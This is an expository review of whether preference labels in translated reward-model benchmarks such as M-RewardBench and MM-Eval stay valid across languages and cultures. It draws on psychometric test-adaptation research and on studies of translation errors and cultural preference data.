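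### What would pin the intercept down

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to deal with the free intercept in *Helping or Herding?* because they combined several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. The median is meaningless if each model shifts its scores for a prompt by its own arbitrary amount. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. Rewards of 7 and 6 have a squared sum of 169, while 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap but a squared sum of 0, so training pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero. If the training data includes parallel items, this should pull English and Hindi rewards towards the same centre.

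The penalty treats a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones alike, so it can discard real differences in quality between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by using reward models to select the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. When they subtracted the model's average score for a prompt from each of its scores on that prompt, the ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

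They also trained small reward models with and without the goal of matching each prompt's average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without this goal had higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But these models were worse at estimating rating levels, and the responses they selected were 0.118 points less helpful. The experiments didn't compare languages, but the mathematics is the same when the prompts are translations of one another.

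Human ratings of single responses determine the intercept for each prompt, because the training penalty grows when the rewards for that prompt are too high or too low on average. But the intercept then also reflects the raters' habits. If Hindi speakers give higher ratings than English speakers to equally good answers, the reward model will learn the same difference.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that people give more reliable labels when they compare answers to different prompts, because the quality gaps are larger. If bilingual people compared English answers with Hindi ones in this way, their choices would also tie the two intercepts together, since f would no longer be the same on both sides. But they would have to ignore the language while judging the quality, which may be difficult.

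### Forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists have long used the cancellation on purpose. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose which of two or more statements describes them best, instead of rating each statement, such as "In difficult situations I stay calm", on a scale. This prevents them from agreeing with everything or avoiding the ends of the scale. *Development and Validation of the Behavioral Tendencies Questionnaire* lists among the format's benefits that it removes biases that act uniformly on all items.

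Choосing between two answers shows only how a person's own traits compare with one another. Two people may both pick "calm" over "sociable" even though one is very calm and the other is not very calm but even less sociable. Traditional scoring gives everyone the same total across all traits. Psychologists call such scores ipsative and can't use them to compare one person with another.

More recent methods build on a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. As Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, set it out, each statement has a utility for the person who reads it:

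utility = average utility + loading × trait + error

The person picks the statement with the higher utility, so only differences between utilities affect the choice. Here too, the analyst has to fix the zero and the unit by convention. The model allows some comparison between people, but it doesn't fully recover the information the format discards. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated questionnaires in which agreeing with a statement always meant having more of a trait. The estimated scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

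In *Assessment of differential statement functioning in ipsative tests with multidimensional forced-choice items*, Qiu and Wang study cases in which one statement in a set has a different utility for different groups. Translation can cause the same problem in a preference item by making one response sound stilted and leaving the other intact. Suppose the utility gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 1 in English and 0.5 in Hindi. The chosen response may have lost half a unit, or the rejected one may have gained it, and the choices are the same either way. *Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments* explains that researchers therefore test a whole set of statements for bias. If an item fails such a test, a bilingual reader has to find out which response the translation damaged.

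These tests also need anchors, which are whole sets of statements. The same manuscript describes simulations by Lee and colleagues (2021) in which the analysis found biased sets more than 95% of the time under most conditions when the anchors were sound. Accuracy was far lower when every set except the one under test was treated as unbiased. The same problem could affect anyone who checks a machine-translated benchmark item by item and assumes the rest of it is unbiased.

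Sample size is another obstacle. Lee and colleagues simulated 500 to 1,000 people per group, while Gureja and colleagues selected 25 evaluators for their benchmark. Many evaluators also share a base model, so 25 of them give less information than 25 unrelated test-takers would.

Morillo, Abad and colleagues compared how people rated personality statements singly with how they chose between the same statements in pairs. The item values from the two formats agreed reasonably well, and discrimination, the counterpart of the loading, agreed best. If language-model judges behave like people in this respect, a judge's sensitivity to quality should be similar whether it grades answers singly or in pairs.

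Researchers who study reward models can compare the score of a response directly with the score of its translation, which reveals a shift that the choices in a forced-choice questionnaire would hide.

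## Adapting a test to another language, and how preference benchmarks were translated

Comparing the score of a response with the score of its translation works only if the translation is as good as the original, and every translated benchmark relies on the same assumption. Psychologists have learned from decades of translating tests not to take this for granted. According to *Translating Tests*, a set of practical guidelines, preparing a test for another cultural group almost always takes more than a literal translation, although many test developers do only that.

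### Construct, method and item bias

Psychologists call a comparison biased if the differences between groups' scores don't correspond to differences in the construct. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) sets out a widely used classification of three sources of bias.

Construct bias occurs when the concept a test is meant to measure differs between groups. Filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, involves more obligations in Chinese societies than in Western ones, such as being ready to support one's parents financially in their old age. A questionnaire based on the Western idea would miss these obligations, while one based on the Chinese idea would include questions that have little to do with what Western respondents mean by filial piety.

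Method bias comes from how researchers run the test, including whom they recruit, which format they use and who gives the instructions. In one experiment, British and Zambian children had to reproduce patterns. The British children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with iron wire, which many Zambian boys use to make models for fun. A researcher who had used only one material would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who was better at the task. Method bias often affects all the items at once, so it shifts the average score. An analysis of the answers alone can't separate this shift from a real difference between the groups.

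Item bias, also called differential item functioning (DIF), affects individual questions. For example, "What is the capital of Poland?" is easier for pupils in central Europe than for Australian pupils who know just as much geography overall.

Van de Vijver and Tanzer point out that a test may be unbiased for comparing Germans with Danes but biased for comparing Germans with Japanese. Likewise, good results for a preference benchmark in Spanish are weak evidence that it works in Hindi.

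All three problems also occur in preference evaluation. If Hindi speakers and English speakers mean different things by a good answer, the construct differs. If a judge gets its instructions in English but grades Hindi answers, any confusion this causes is method bias. The request for words that rhyme with "moon" is an example of item bias.

### Ways of translating a test

The best-known check on a translation is back-translation. One translator translates the test into the new language, a second who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the developers compare the result with the original. This reveals many mistakes, but it can miss a change in difficulty. Van de Vijver and Tanzer repeat a well-known example, the question "Where is a bird with webbed feet most likely to live?" The Swedish version referred to a bird with "swimming feet", which nearly gives away the answer. A competent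 second translator would turn the Swedish phrase back into "webbed feet", and the developers would find no difference.

A committee is more likely to notice the problem, especially if its members include someone who knows the culture and someone who knows what the question is supposed to test. Survey researchers have formalized this approach as TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two or more translators work independently and then discuss their drafts with a reviewer. An adjudicator resolves any remaining issues, and the researchers test the translation on a small group of respondents. They record the problems they found and the decisions they made.

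The International Test Commission, an association of testing organisations and researchers, published the second edition of its guidelines for translating and adapting tests in 2017. Under the guidelines, developers should first check that the construct means much the same thing in both populations. They should then choose translators who know the cultures and the subject as well as the languages, collect pilot data, and test statistically whether the versions are equivalent. They should compare scores between populations only in ways that the level of invariance they have established supports.

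Developers also have to decide how much of the original to keep. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe three options:

- **Application** is a literal translation of the whole test. It is the most common choice and the only one that allows a direct comparison of total scores, but the comparison is valid only if the test is free of all three kinds of bias.
- **Adaptation** keeps some items and rewrites or replaces others. Developers of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory have done this in more than 40 languages. Researchers can still compare people's levels if they use item response theory and treat the shared items as anchors.
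- **Assembly** means writing what is practically a new test. Researchers in Hong Kong did this for personality because Western questionnaires left out dimensions such as "face" and "harmony". Numerical comparisons with the Western tests are then impossible.

These options assume that the test already exists in one language. If developers know from the start that they need several languages, they can write the versions together and avoid idioms that don't translate. *Evaluaciones Multilingües*, a review by Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025), reports that test developers have been moving toward this approach. The review also covers writing separate items in each language, which removes translation errors and makes it easier to write natural, culturally relevant questions, but takes more work and weakens the link between the versions.

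### How often translated items go wrong

Even questions in professionally produced tests often function differently after translation. In 1999, Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci compared the Hebrew and Russian versions of the verbal questions in Israel's university entrance test, including analogies, sentence completions, logic problems and reading comprehension. They found differential item functioning (DIF) in 34% of the questions. In a follow-up study, Allalouf notes that translation generally doesn't produce equivalent tests, but that revising the faulty questions makes them more likely to be free of DIF.

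The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a common way to find such items. Researchers group test-takers by total score, then compare how often speakers of each language in the same group answered a particular item correctly. If Russian speakers with a total of 10 do worse on the item than Hebrew speakers with a total of 10, and the same happens at most other totals, the item is probably harder in Russian. The procedure uses the total score to measure ability, so it works badly if translation has made most of the items harder.

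The statistics identify items that work differently across language groups, but they don't explain why. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, therefore combined three statistical methods with a review of the items' content. They compared English-speaking and French-speaking pupils in Canada on sixth-grade mathematics and social studies tests.

A test without words can still be biased. The Cattell Culture Fair Intelligence Test consists of drawings and was designed to be fair across cultures. When researchers used it to compare American and Nigerian students in 1981, they had to remove 24 of its 46 items because these either showed bias or didn't fit the measurement model. Van de Vijver and Tanzer use the case to warn that a test with so many items removed may no longer cover the whole construct.

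### How M-RewardBench was made

M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues' translation of RewardBench, is closest to an application, with some deletions. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and responses into 23 languages, had people check the translations, and removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or depended on something specific to English.

These English-bound items came in three types. Some depended on English words, like the rhymes for "moon". Others depended on letters, such as a request to define a new language with words like "IL9op". The third type depended on grammar. For example, one prompt asks for corrections to a sentence containing "the vibes, and the food were exquisite", and the chosen response removes the comma and explains why. A translation into a language with different comma rules may contain no error to correct.

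Gureja and colleagues also removed some coding tasks that machine translation handled badly, such as questions about Excel functions. The section sizes before and after show where the losses fell:

| Section | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 296 | 62 (17%) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 407 | 49 (11%) |
| Safety | 740 | 736 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1,430 | 1 (0.1%) |
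| Total | 2,985 | 2,869 | 116 (4%) |

The overall loss of 4% is small, but almost all of it comes from the two chat sections. Judging rhyme, spelling and grammar is part of judging writing, and the translated benchmark tests these skills less than the original does. English scores on the full RewardBench and Hindi scores on M-RewardBench therefore come from slightly different tests.

Google Translate translated M-RewardBench, and people checked and filtered the output. Later descriptions of the benchmark as professionally translated by humans are wrong. Gureja and colleagues say they didn't explore how human translations would affect the results.

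### What the native speakers checked

To find out whether the labels had survived, Gureja and colleagues showed native speakers a sample of translated items, with the two responses in random order, and asked which response they preferred. They calculated how often the answers matched the original labels, both before and after they had filtered and refined the data:

| Language | Agreement before | Agreement after |
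|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Gureja and colleagues concluded that their process preserved the original preferences. They attributed most of the disagreements to annotation errors in the Safety section, where an annotator had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. They discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the section was meant to test.

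Some of these disagreements may have been mistakes. An annotator who wasn't told that the section rewards refusals would naturally pick the more helpful answer. But a native speaker can also understand the item and still think that the refusal is worse. Gureja and colleagues give an example of disagreement over an Indonesian item that asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a large number of sleeping pills. One response refuses to discuss it, and the other explains that this can cause serious complications or death. The refusal isn't obviously the better answer in any language. If researchers resolve such cases by explaining the intended answer to the annotator, they can erase a real difference of opinion.

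The revision also changes what the second column means. The first column tests the labels, because the annotators were choosing for themselves. The second was calculated after the researchers had removed faulty items and reconciled the remaining answers with the purpose of the section, which was bound to raise agreement. A figure of 98% shows that the cleaned labels are consistent with the benchmark's rules, not that 98% of Spanish speakers, or even of new annotators, would choose the same responses.

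The first column is hard to interpret without a matching figure for English, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zheng and colleagues found that human experts agreed about 80% of the time in English, which is no higher than the 80% to 87% here, so translation may have damaged few of the labels. Researchers could check this by giving the same items in English to English speakers who don't know the labels and comparing the rates.

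The three languages all have at least a moderate amount of text available for training models. Gureja and colleagues don't report the same check for Hebrew, Persian or Greek, which are more worrying because several evaluators had their lowest scores in them.

### Accuracy in 23 languages

Every evaluator that Gureja and colleagues tested did worse on the translated benchmark than on the English one. Judges lost 3 points of accuracy on average, and no judge lost more than about 6. Reward models lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 in the worst cases. (The reward models include chatbots trained directly on preference items, whose own word probabilities serve as a reward.)

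The size of the drop varied by section. The first column of figures below shows the average losses that Gureja and colleagues report for the ten evaluators with the highest multilingual scores. The other two columns average the individual results separately for the seven judges and the three reward models among those ten.

| Section | All ten | Seven judges | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
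| Chat | 6.2 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 6.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

(The text of the paper gives 5.96 as the drop for Chat Hard, but in its table of results this is the figure for Safety. The published averages also differ slightly from the averages of the ten individual results.)

On Chat, the judges lost almost no accuracy, while two of the three reward models lost more than 20 points, a difference that the average obscures. Both groups evaluated the same translations, so most of the contrast between good and bad answers must have survived translation. The reward models may be worse at languages other than English. They may also have relied in English on cues that translation weakened, such as a polished style, while the judges relied more on content.

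Much of the Reasoning section is computer code, and a correct program remains correct whatever language the request is in. This may explain the small drop there. An evaluator's score on such items is weak evidence of how well it judges Hindi prose.

The ranking of the evaluators changed less than their scores. The rank correlation between English accuracy and average accuracy in the other languages was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer looking for the strongest evaluator overall would therefore reach a similar answer with either benchmark.

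Gureja and colleagues also repeated the test with translations from NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta that generally translates less well than Google Translate. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations. The top score, for example, was 83.5% with Google and 81.2% with NLLB. The evaluators, original items and labels were the same in both tests, so translation quality must account for the difference. For judges, the difference is comparable in size to much of their 3-point drop from English. The experiment didn't include expert human translations, so we can't tell from it how much further they would raise accuracy.

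### How much accuracy translation errors cost

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, made a more direct estimate using ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They studied three English tests, covering school science, academic knowledge and mathematical word problems, that DeepL, a commercial translation service, had translated into European languages. Eight language models' answers to 651 translated questions gave them 4,993 observations.

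Poor performance on a translated question can have several causes, and the study tried to separate them. Language models marked the errors in each translation, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also marked flaws in the English originals. Thellmann and colleagues then fitted this formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aT + bS + cE + d)))

T is 1 if the translation contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, S is 1 if the English original has a flaw. E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly, and including it adjusts for much of the question's difficulty. The last term, d, adjusts for the language, the test and the model. The value of a therefore reflects how much worse models do on faulty translations when the other terms are equal.

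Faulty translations lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model marked the errors. When Thellmann and colleagues looked only at questions the tested model had answered correctly in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Flaws in the English originals had a smaller and less certain effect.

GPT-5.2 flagged at least one translation error in 63% of the observations. Such errors lowered accuracy by 6.76 points, or about 4.3 points when averaged over all observations.

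These estimates depend on how well the models found the errors. When Thellmann and colleagues compared the models with professional translators on 225 items, GPT-5.2 came closest, but it found only 44% of the passages the translators had marked. The other three language models found between 8% and 17%. Missed errors leave some faulty translations in the error-free group, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small. But errors may also be more common in questions that are hard to read in any language, and the adjustment for English may not remove all of that difference.

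Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the eight models would have ranked without translation errors, and found almost no change. They read this as a sign that errors penalise all models about equally. But the formula makes this result hard to avoid. It uses a single value of a for all eight models, and they all answered translations from the same set, so removing the errors raises every model's estimated accuracy by a similar amount. A formula with a separate effect for each model would test this better. M-RewardBench gives some reason to expect differences, because weaker translations affected some types of evaluator more than others.

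A loss of 4.3 points is larger than the average drop of 3 points for judges on M-RewardBench and about half the drop for reward models. The figures come from different tasks, languages and translation systems, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, translation errors can lower scores enough to explain much of the gap that researchers might otherwise attribute to a judge's poor command of a language.

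### Repaired and damaged answers

A translated exam question has an advantage over a translated preference item because its answer key is separate from the translated text. A mistake in the translation usually makes the question harder. A preference item tests the difference between two responses, and translation can change that difference because it rewrites both.

Machine translation can repair a bad answer, because translation systems learn to write normal sentences and may leave out clumsy phrasing, bad grammar or a misplaced comma. Thellmann and colleagues give an example from a science question in which the odd English phrase "rate of speed" became "speed" in Danish. This is harmless in an exam question. But if a response was rejected for its awkward wording, the same correction would remove the reason for the label.

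Translation can also introduce errors into a good answer. In the same study, a Slovenian translation of a word problem changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. A Danish translation turned a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time. If such an error occurred in the chosen response of a preference item, an evaluator that spotted it and picked the other response would be marked wrong even though its choice was correct.

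In the model from the previous section, both kinds of error narrow the quality gap and so lower pairwise accuracy. If translation damages the rejected response instead, the gap grows and accuracy rises. Translation errors can thus make a preference item easier, which rarely happens with exam questions. If translation damages both responses equally, accuracy stays the same, although the text may be unpleasant to read.

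Translation is unlikely to damage both responses equally when they differ a lot in length or style. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), an audit of the same European translations, found that longer texts tended to receive lower scores from an automatic measure of translation quality. The correlation reached about −0.75 for German versions of one test. The measure may be biased against long texts, but a longer translation also has more places for errors. If the chosen response is a strong chatbot's detailed answer and the rejected one is a weak chatbot's brief answer, translation may do more harm to the chosen one.

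The audit also found that 327 of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, a test in which models pick the best continuation of a text, had at least one translation with empty answer options. DeepL seems to have had trouble processing options that were sentence fragments. A simple program can find empty options, but a translation that fixes a flaw in the original response looks like a good translation. To find one, a reader has to know why the original response was the worse one.

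### Writing items in each language

Concerns about such errors led Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) to create a different kind of benchmark, *MM-Eval*. It was released at about the same time as M-RewardBench and has 4,981 items in its five main sections. The researchers argue that developers should avoid translating whole preference datasets by machine because this can invalidate the labels. In psychologists' terms, most of MM-Eval is closer to assembly than to application.

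The two approaches differ most clearly on language-specific skills. Gureja and colleagues deleted the request for rhymes. Son and colleagues instead used questions about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike. They based these on word lists for each of six languages, compiled by people with a background in linguistics or language teaching. The questions differ between languages, but each tests a real feature of its own language.

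The other sections use a mixture of methods:

- **Chat** takes its pairs from conversations in seven languages that people wrote and ranked.
- **Reasoning** starts from mathematics questions that exist in 11 languages. A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question in the question's own language, and Son and colleagues drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random.
- **Language Hallucination** tests whether evaluators notice words from the wrong language. GPT-4o translated English prompts and wrote the answers, native speakers revised or discarded them, and GPT-4o then inserted foreign words to create the rejected responses.
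- **Safety** pairs a refusal with a harmful answer in ten languages.

In the Safety section, Google Translate translated the harmful responses from English, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent, and they consider the labels valid because the chosen responses are both safer and better written. The labels may well be right, but an evaluator could pick the correct response by preferring fluent text, without recognising that the other one is dangerous.

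Few evaluators seem to have benefited from this shortcut. Eight of the 12 that Son and colleagues tested scored below 50% on Safety, which is worse than guessing and means they usually chose the harmful answer even though it was less fluent. GPT-4o scored 38% and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 8%. The shortcut could still have inflated the other evaluators' scores, including the highest, a reward model's 82%.

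Because the items in the main sections aren't parallel, MM-Eval is of limited use for comparing languages. No section covers more than 11 of the 18 languages, so overall averages for two languages can also rest on different mixtures of tasks. (A separate section with the same content in 122 languages tests whether scores are consistent.)

If the goal is to choose an evaluator for many languages, items written for those languages may be more informative. Son and colleagues checked how well different benchmarks predicted an evaluator's success at picking the best of several answers. Rankings on MM-Eval correlated positively with success at this task, and the correlation was statistically significant, while rankings on English-only and machine-translated benchmarks showed no such correlation. But the comparison included only about a dozen evaluators, so a benchmark could miss significance and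 still be useful.

Research on other kinds of benchmark suggests the same. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark results with human judgements of language models. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 with a knowledge test written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 with two translations of a similar English test. The Chinese test also covers different material, so better wording may explain only part of its higher correlation.

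Translation is still the fallback for languages with too few annotators. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, used machine translation to extend tests of four tasks to 198 languages. They concluded that the method isn't yet fully reliable but can help track progress where no human-made test exists. Their results also suggest that existing multilingual benchmarks overestimate how well models handle lower-resource languages, because of which languages they include.

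## Whether the better answer is the same answer in every culture

A translated benchmark keeps the labels of the English original, so its developers assume that the better answer in English is also the better answer in Hindi or Arabic. Even a perfect translation does not test this assumption, and people in different places may want different things from an answer.

### Construct equivalence

A comparison between cultures has construct equivalence, meaning it is free of construct bias, if it measures the same construct in each culture. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) gives happiness as an example of how this can fail. North Americans tend to derive happiness from personal achievement, while East Asians tend to associate it with close relationships and a balance of good and bad feelings.

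Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe how a researcher could check whether loneliness means the same thing in Austria and China. The researcher asks random adults in both countries to list the traits and behaviours of lonely people. If the lists are nearly identical, the researcher can use one questionnaire in both countries, and factor analysis can show whether the answers have the same structure. If the lists differ, each country needs some questions of its own. The researcher then has to check indirectly, by seeing whether the scores correlate with related measures as loneliness should.

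Comparing the structure of the answers is a test of configural invariance. Passing it supports construct equivalence but doesn't prove it, because the analysis covers only the questions asked. Filial piety is the standard example of a concept that differs between cultures. Yet in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Filial Piety and Palliative Care Knowledge*, a 16-item questionnaire passed the configural and metric tests between Singapore and Australia, and ten of the items also had equal intercepts. The two groups may still disagree about obligations that the questionnaire leaves out.

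Suppose people in two countries grade chatbot answers on qualities such as accuracy, politeness, directness and willingness to refuse. Configural invariance fails if grades for directness correlate with grades for clarity in one country and with grades for rudeness in the other.

The comparison with loneliness is limited, though, because loneliness explains why someone agrees with a statement about feeling left out, whereas politeness is part of what makes an answer good. Two people can therefore agree on how accurate and polite two answers are and still prefer different ones. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for politeness, and answer B scores 6 and 7. Someone who weights accuracy at 70% and politeness at 30% rates A at 6.8 and B at 6.3. Someone who weights them equally rates A at 6 and B at 6.5. If B were both less accurate and less polite than A, both people would choose A,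 whatever their weights.

### Language and culture

Translated benchmarks usually have one version per language, but a language can cover many cultures. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArabPref, a set of preference items for the 22 Arab League countries in English and Modern Standard Arabic. On alcohol, the preferred answer is strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, drinking only in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and a more liberal approach in Lebanon. In the preferred answers on holding hands in public, couples should avoid it in Egypt and Syria but may do it in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities, so a single Arabic label for either question would be wrong in some countries.

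ArabPref is weaker evidence of how many people hold these views. A language model wrote the items from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. Two or three annotators per country then checked the test items, and annotators rejected about 15% of the original candidates. Advice for travellers may make a country look more uniform than it does to the people who live there.

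A country can also contain several cultures. He and van de Vijver describe a cognitive test for South African children with one version based on Afrikaans culture and another on Tswana culture. Children from each group did better on the version designed for them. The study was about familiarity rather than preference, but it shows why a label for "South Africa" might not suit all South Africans.

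The best answer can depend on the place even when everyone agrees on what makes an answer good. "How fast can I drive in town?" should be answered in kilometres per hour in France and miles per hour in Britain. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) covers choices of this kind, and the United Kingdom is a hard case because it mixes metric and imperial units. Some annotators also proposed units that the researchers hadn't expected, such as the Japanese jō and the Korean pyeong for the size of a room. Readers in all these countries want the same thing, a measurement they can use without converting it.

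Where a question is set may also matter more than where the rater lives. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that the country in which a scenario was set was the strongest predictor of whether participants favoured following the local culture, ahead of the participant's own country. The label for "How should I greet my host in Japan?" could therefore stay the same in every language, but probably not if the question left out "in Japan". Participants also agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, so outsiders may find a culture's rules clearer than insiders do.

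### The argument for keeping the English labels

The argument for carrying labels over to a translation has three premises:

1. The translation preserves the content of both answers.
2. The quality of an answer depends only on its content.
3. People everywhere give the same weight to the parts of that content, such as accuracy and caution.

If all three are true, the label carries over. It can also carry over if one is false, as long as the better answer is better by a wide margin or in every respect.

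Translation doesn't always preserve content, as in the Slovenian word problem with metres in place of feet, but strong models seem to have little trouble understanding translated mathematics. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted the mistakes that one strong model made in 11 languages on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition. Most were errors of logic or calculation rather than misreadings of the question, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were.

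The claim that quality depends only on content is harder to defend. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) wrote 48 short conversations in English, each with five possible replies that gave the same message in different styles. In one, a student describes the study routine they adopted after failing an exam, in tones ranging from proud to humble. Annotators from eight countries picked the most appropriate reply. Those from the Netherlands favoured directness, Americans favoured more self-disclosure, and Nigerians favoured more insistence when offering food and gifts. With only three annotators per country, these differences could easily reflect the individuals rather than their cultures. The replies were also written as conversation between friends or colleagues, not as answers from a chatbot.

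Style also mattered in PRISM, a much larger dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that people gave higher ratings to answers that were longer, contained numbered points or ended with a question, and lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "As an AI". Such features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, but they can still affect which of two similarly good answers is rated higher, and translation may change them.

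### What people in different countries prefer

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. They broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

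The ranking of the models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. These differences can't come from translation, because everyone used English. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy, and participants chose their own topics, so some of the differences may be due to chance or to those choices. The sample also leans heavily towards the West, with over 40% of it from the United States and Britain.

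*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the labels of a translated benchmark. It reports a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professionals translated 60 everyday prompts and their answers. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four answers apiece: two that expressed opposite values, one balanced answer and one ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3. The opposite values were, for example, traditional and secular, or security and self-expression.

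In every country, people's average position was near the middle, but many people clearly favoured each combination of values. A single label for the better answer would therefore misrepresent many Americans even before translation. The researchers chose the answers to bring out such differences, so the survey probably shows more disagreement than typical benchmark items would.

Ordinary chatbot answers can be too similar to reveal cultural differences in preference. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt from a single model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values or an emphasis on security. In their example, someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies are secular, a religious reader will pick the better-written one and appear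 to agree with everyone else. This lack of choice could partly explain why native speakers agree so often with M-RewardBench's labels.

The same researchers therefore prompted a model to write more varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons in this dataset, Community Alignment, are not in English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much annotators disagree. *PALMs* (2026) used the data to train a separate model for each country, and translated everything into English so that language differences wouldn't affect the comparison. This works only if the translation preserves the reasons for people's choices, which is the assumption in question.

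*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models do better with local data. It compared a general reward model's choices with those of PRISM participants in seven countries. The model agreed with participants 59% of the time on average, ranging from 52% in Mexico to 64% in South Africa. Further training on each country's ratings raised the average to 62%. Agreement rose by nine percentage points in Mexico but fell by two in South Africa.

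This is a modest gain, and some of it may have nothing to do with culture. Training on any PRISM ratings would teach the model about the dataset's short answers and controversial topics. Training on an equal number of ratings from a different country would help separate this effect from the effect of culture. Even with local data, the model disagreed with people more than a third of the time, which suggests individual taste and inconsistent ratings matter at least as much as nationality.

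Some preferences seem to be widely shared. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected over 2,100 judgements from people who compared pairs of morals for stories in 14 languages. They strongly preferred a moral written for the story they had read to one written for another story, and preferred morals written by language models to morals written by people.

Other datasets cover more countries or topics but have gaps of their own:

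- **PLURAL** has about 500,000 items for 20 countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, had language models write them from 2,000 people's answers to a survey of values. From these items, a classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time, against 20% by chance. National differences in values are therefore detectable, but the survey participants never judged a chatbot's answer.
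- **CARE** contains preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. *CARE* (2025) reports high agreement among annotators of the same culture, but most of them were international students.
- **compar:IA** is the French government's website for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026) describes plans to collect tens of thousands of votes in each of several other languages with the same procedure.

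### Which labels carry over

The case for shared labels is strongest in mathematics and code. A program that crashes is worse than one that works, and hardly anyone would choose politeness over correctness. But we may learn little about other languages from benchmarks made of such items.

Skorobogat and colleagues tested six open models, two versions each of Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. The models' ranking on the translated mathematics test had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on an English one, which for six models means that only two neighbours swapped places. The correlation with ratings on LMArena, where users compare chatbots' answers, was −0.09.

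They found a similar pattern for INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge with questions written in each language. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.83 with an English knowledge test and at −0.26 with users' ratings. The gaps between models on these benchmarks thus mostly reflected skill at mathematics or factual recall, not how well they wrote in other languages. A test of how well models preserved meaning when translating a text into another language and back correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings.

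The study tested only six models, in three related pairs, and all were chatbots rather than evaluators. But half of M-RewardBench is mathematics and code, so its scores may follow the same pattern.

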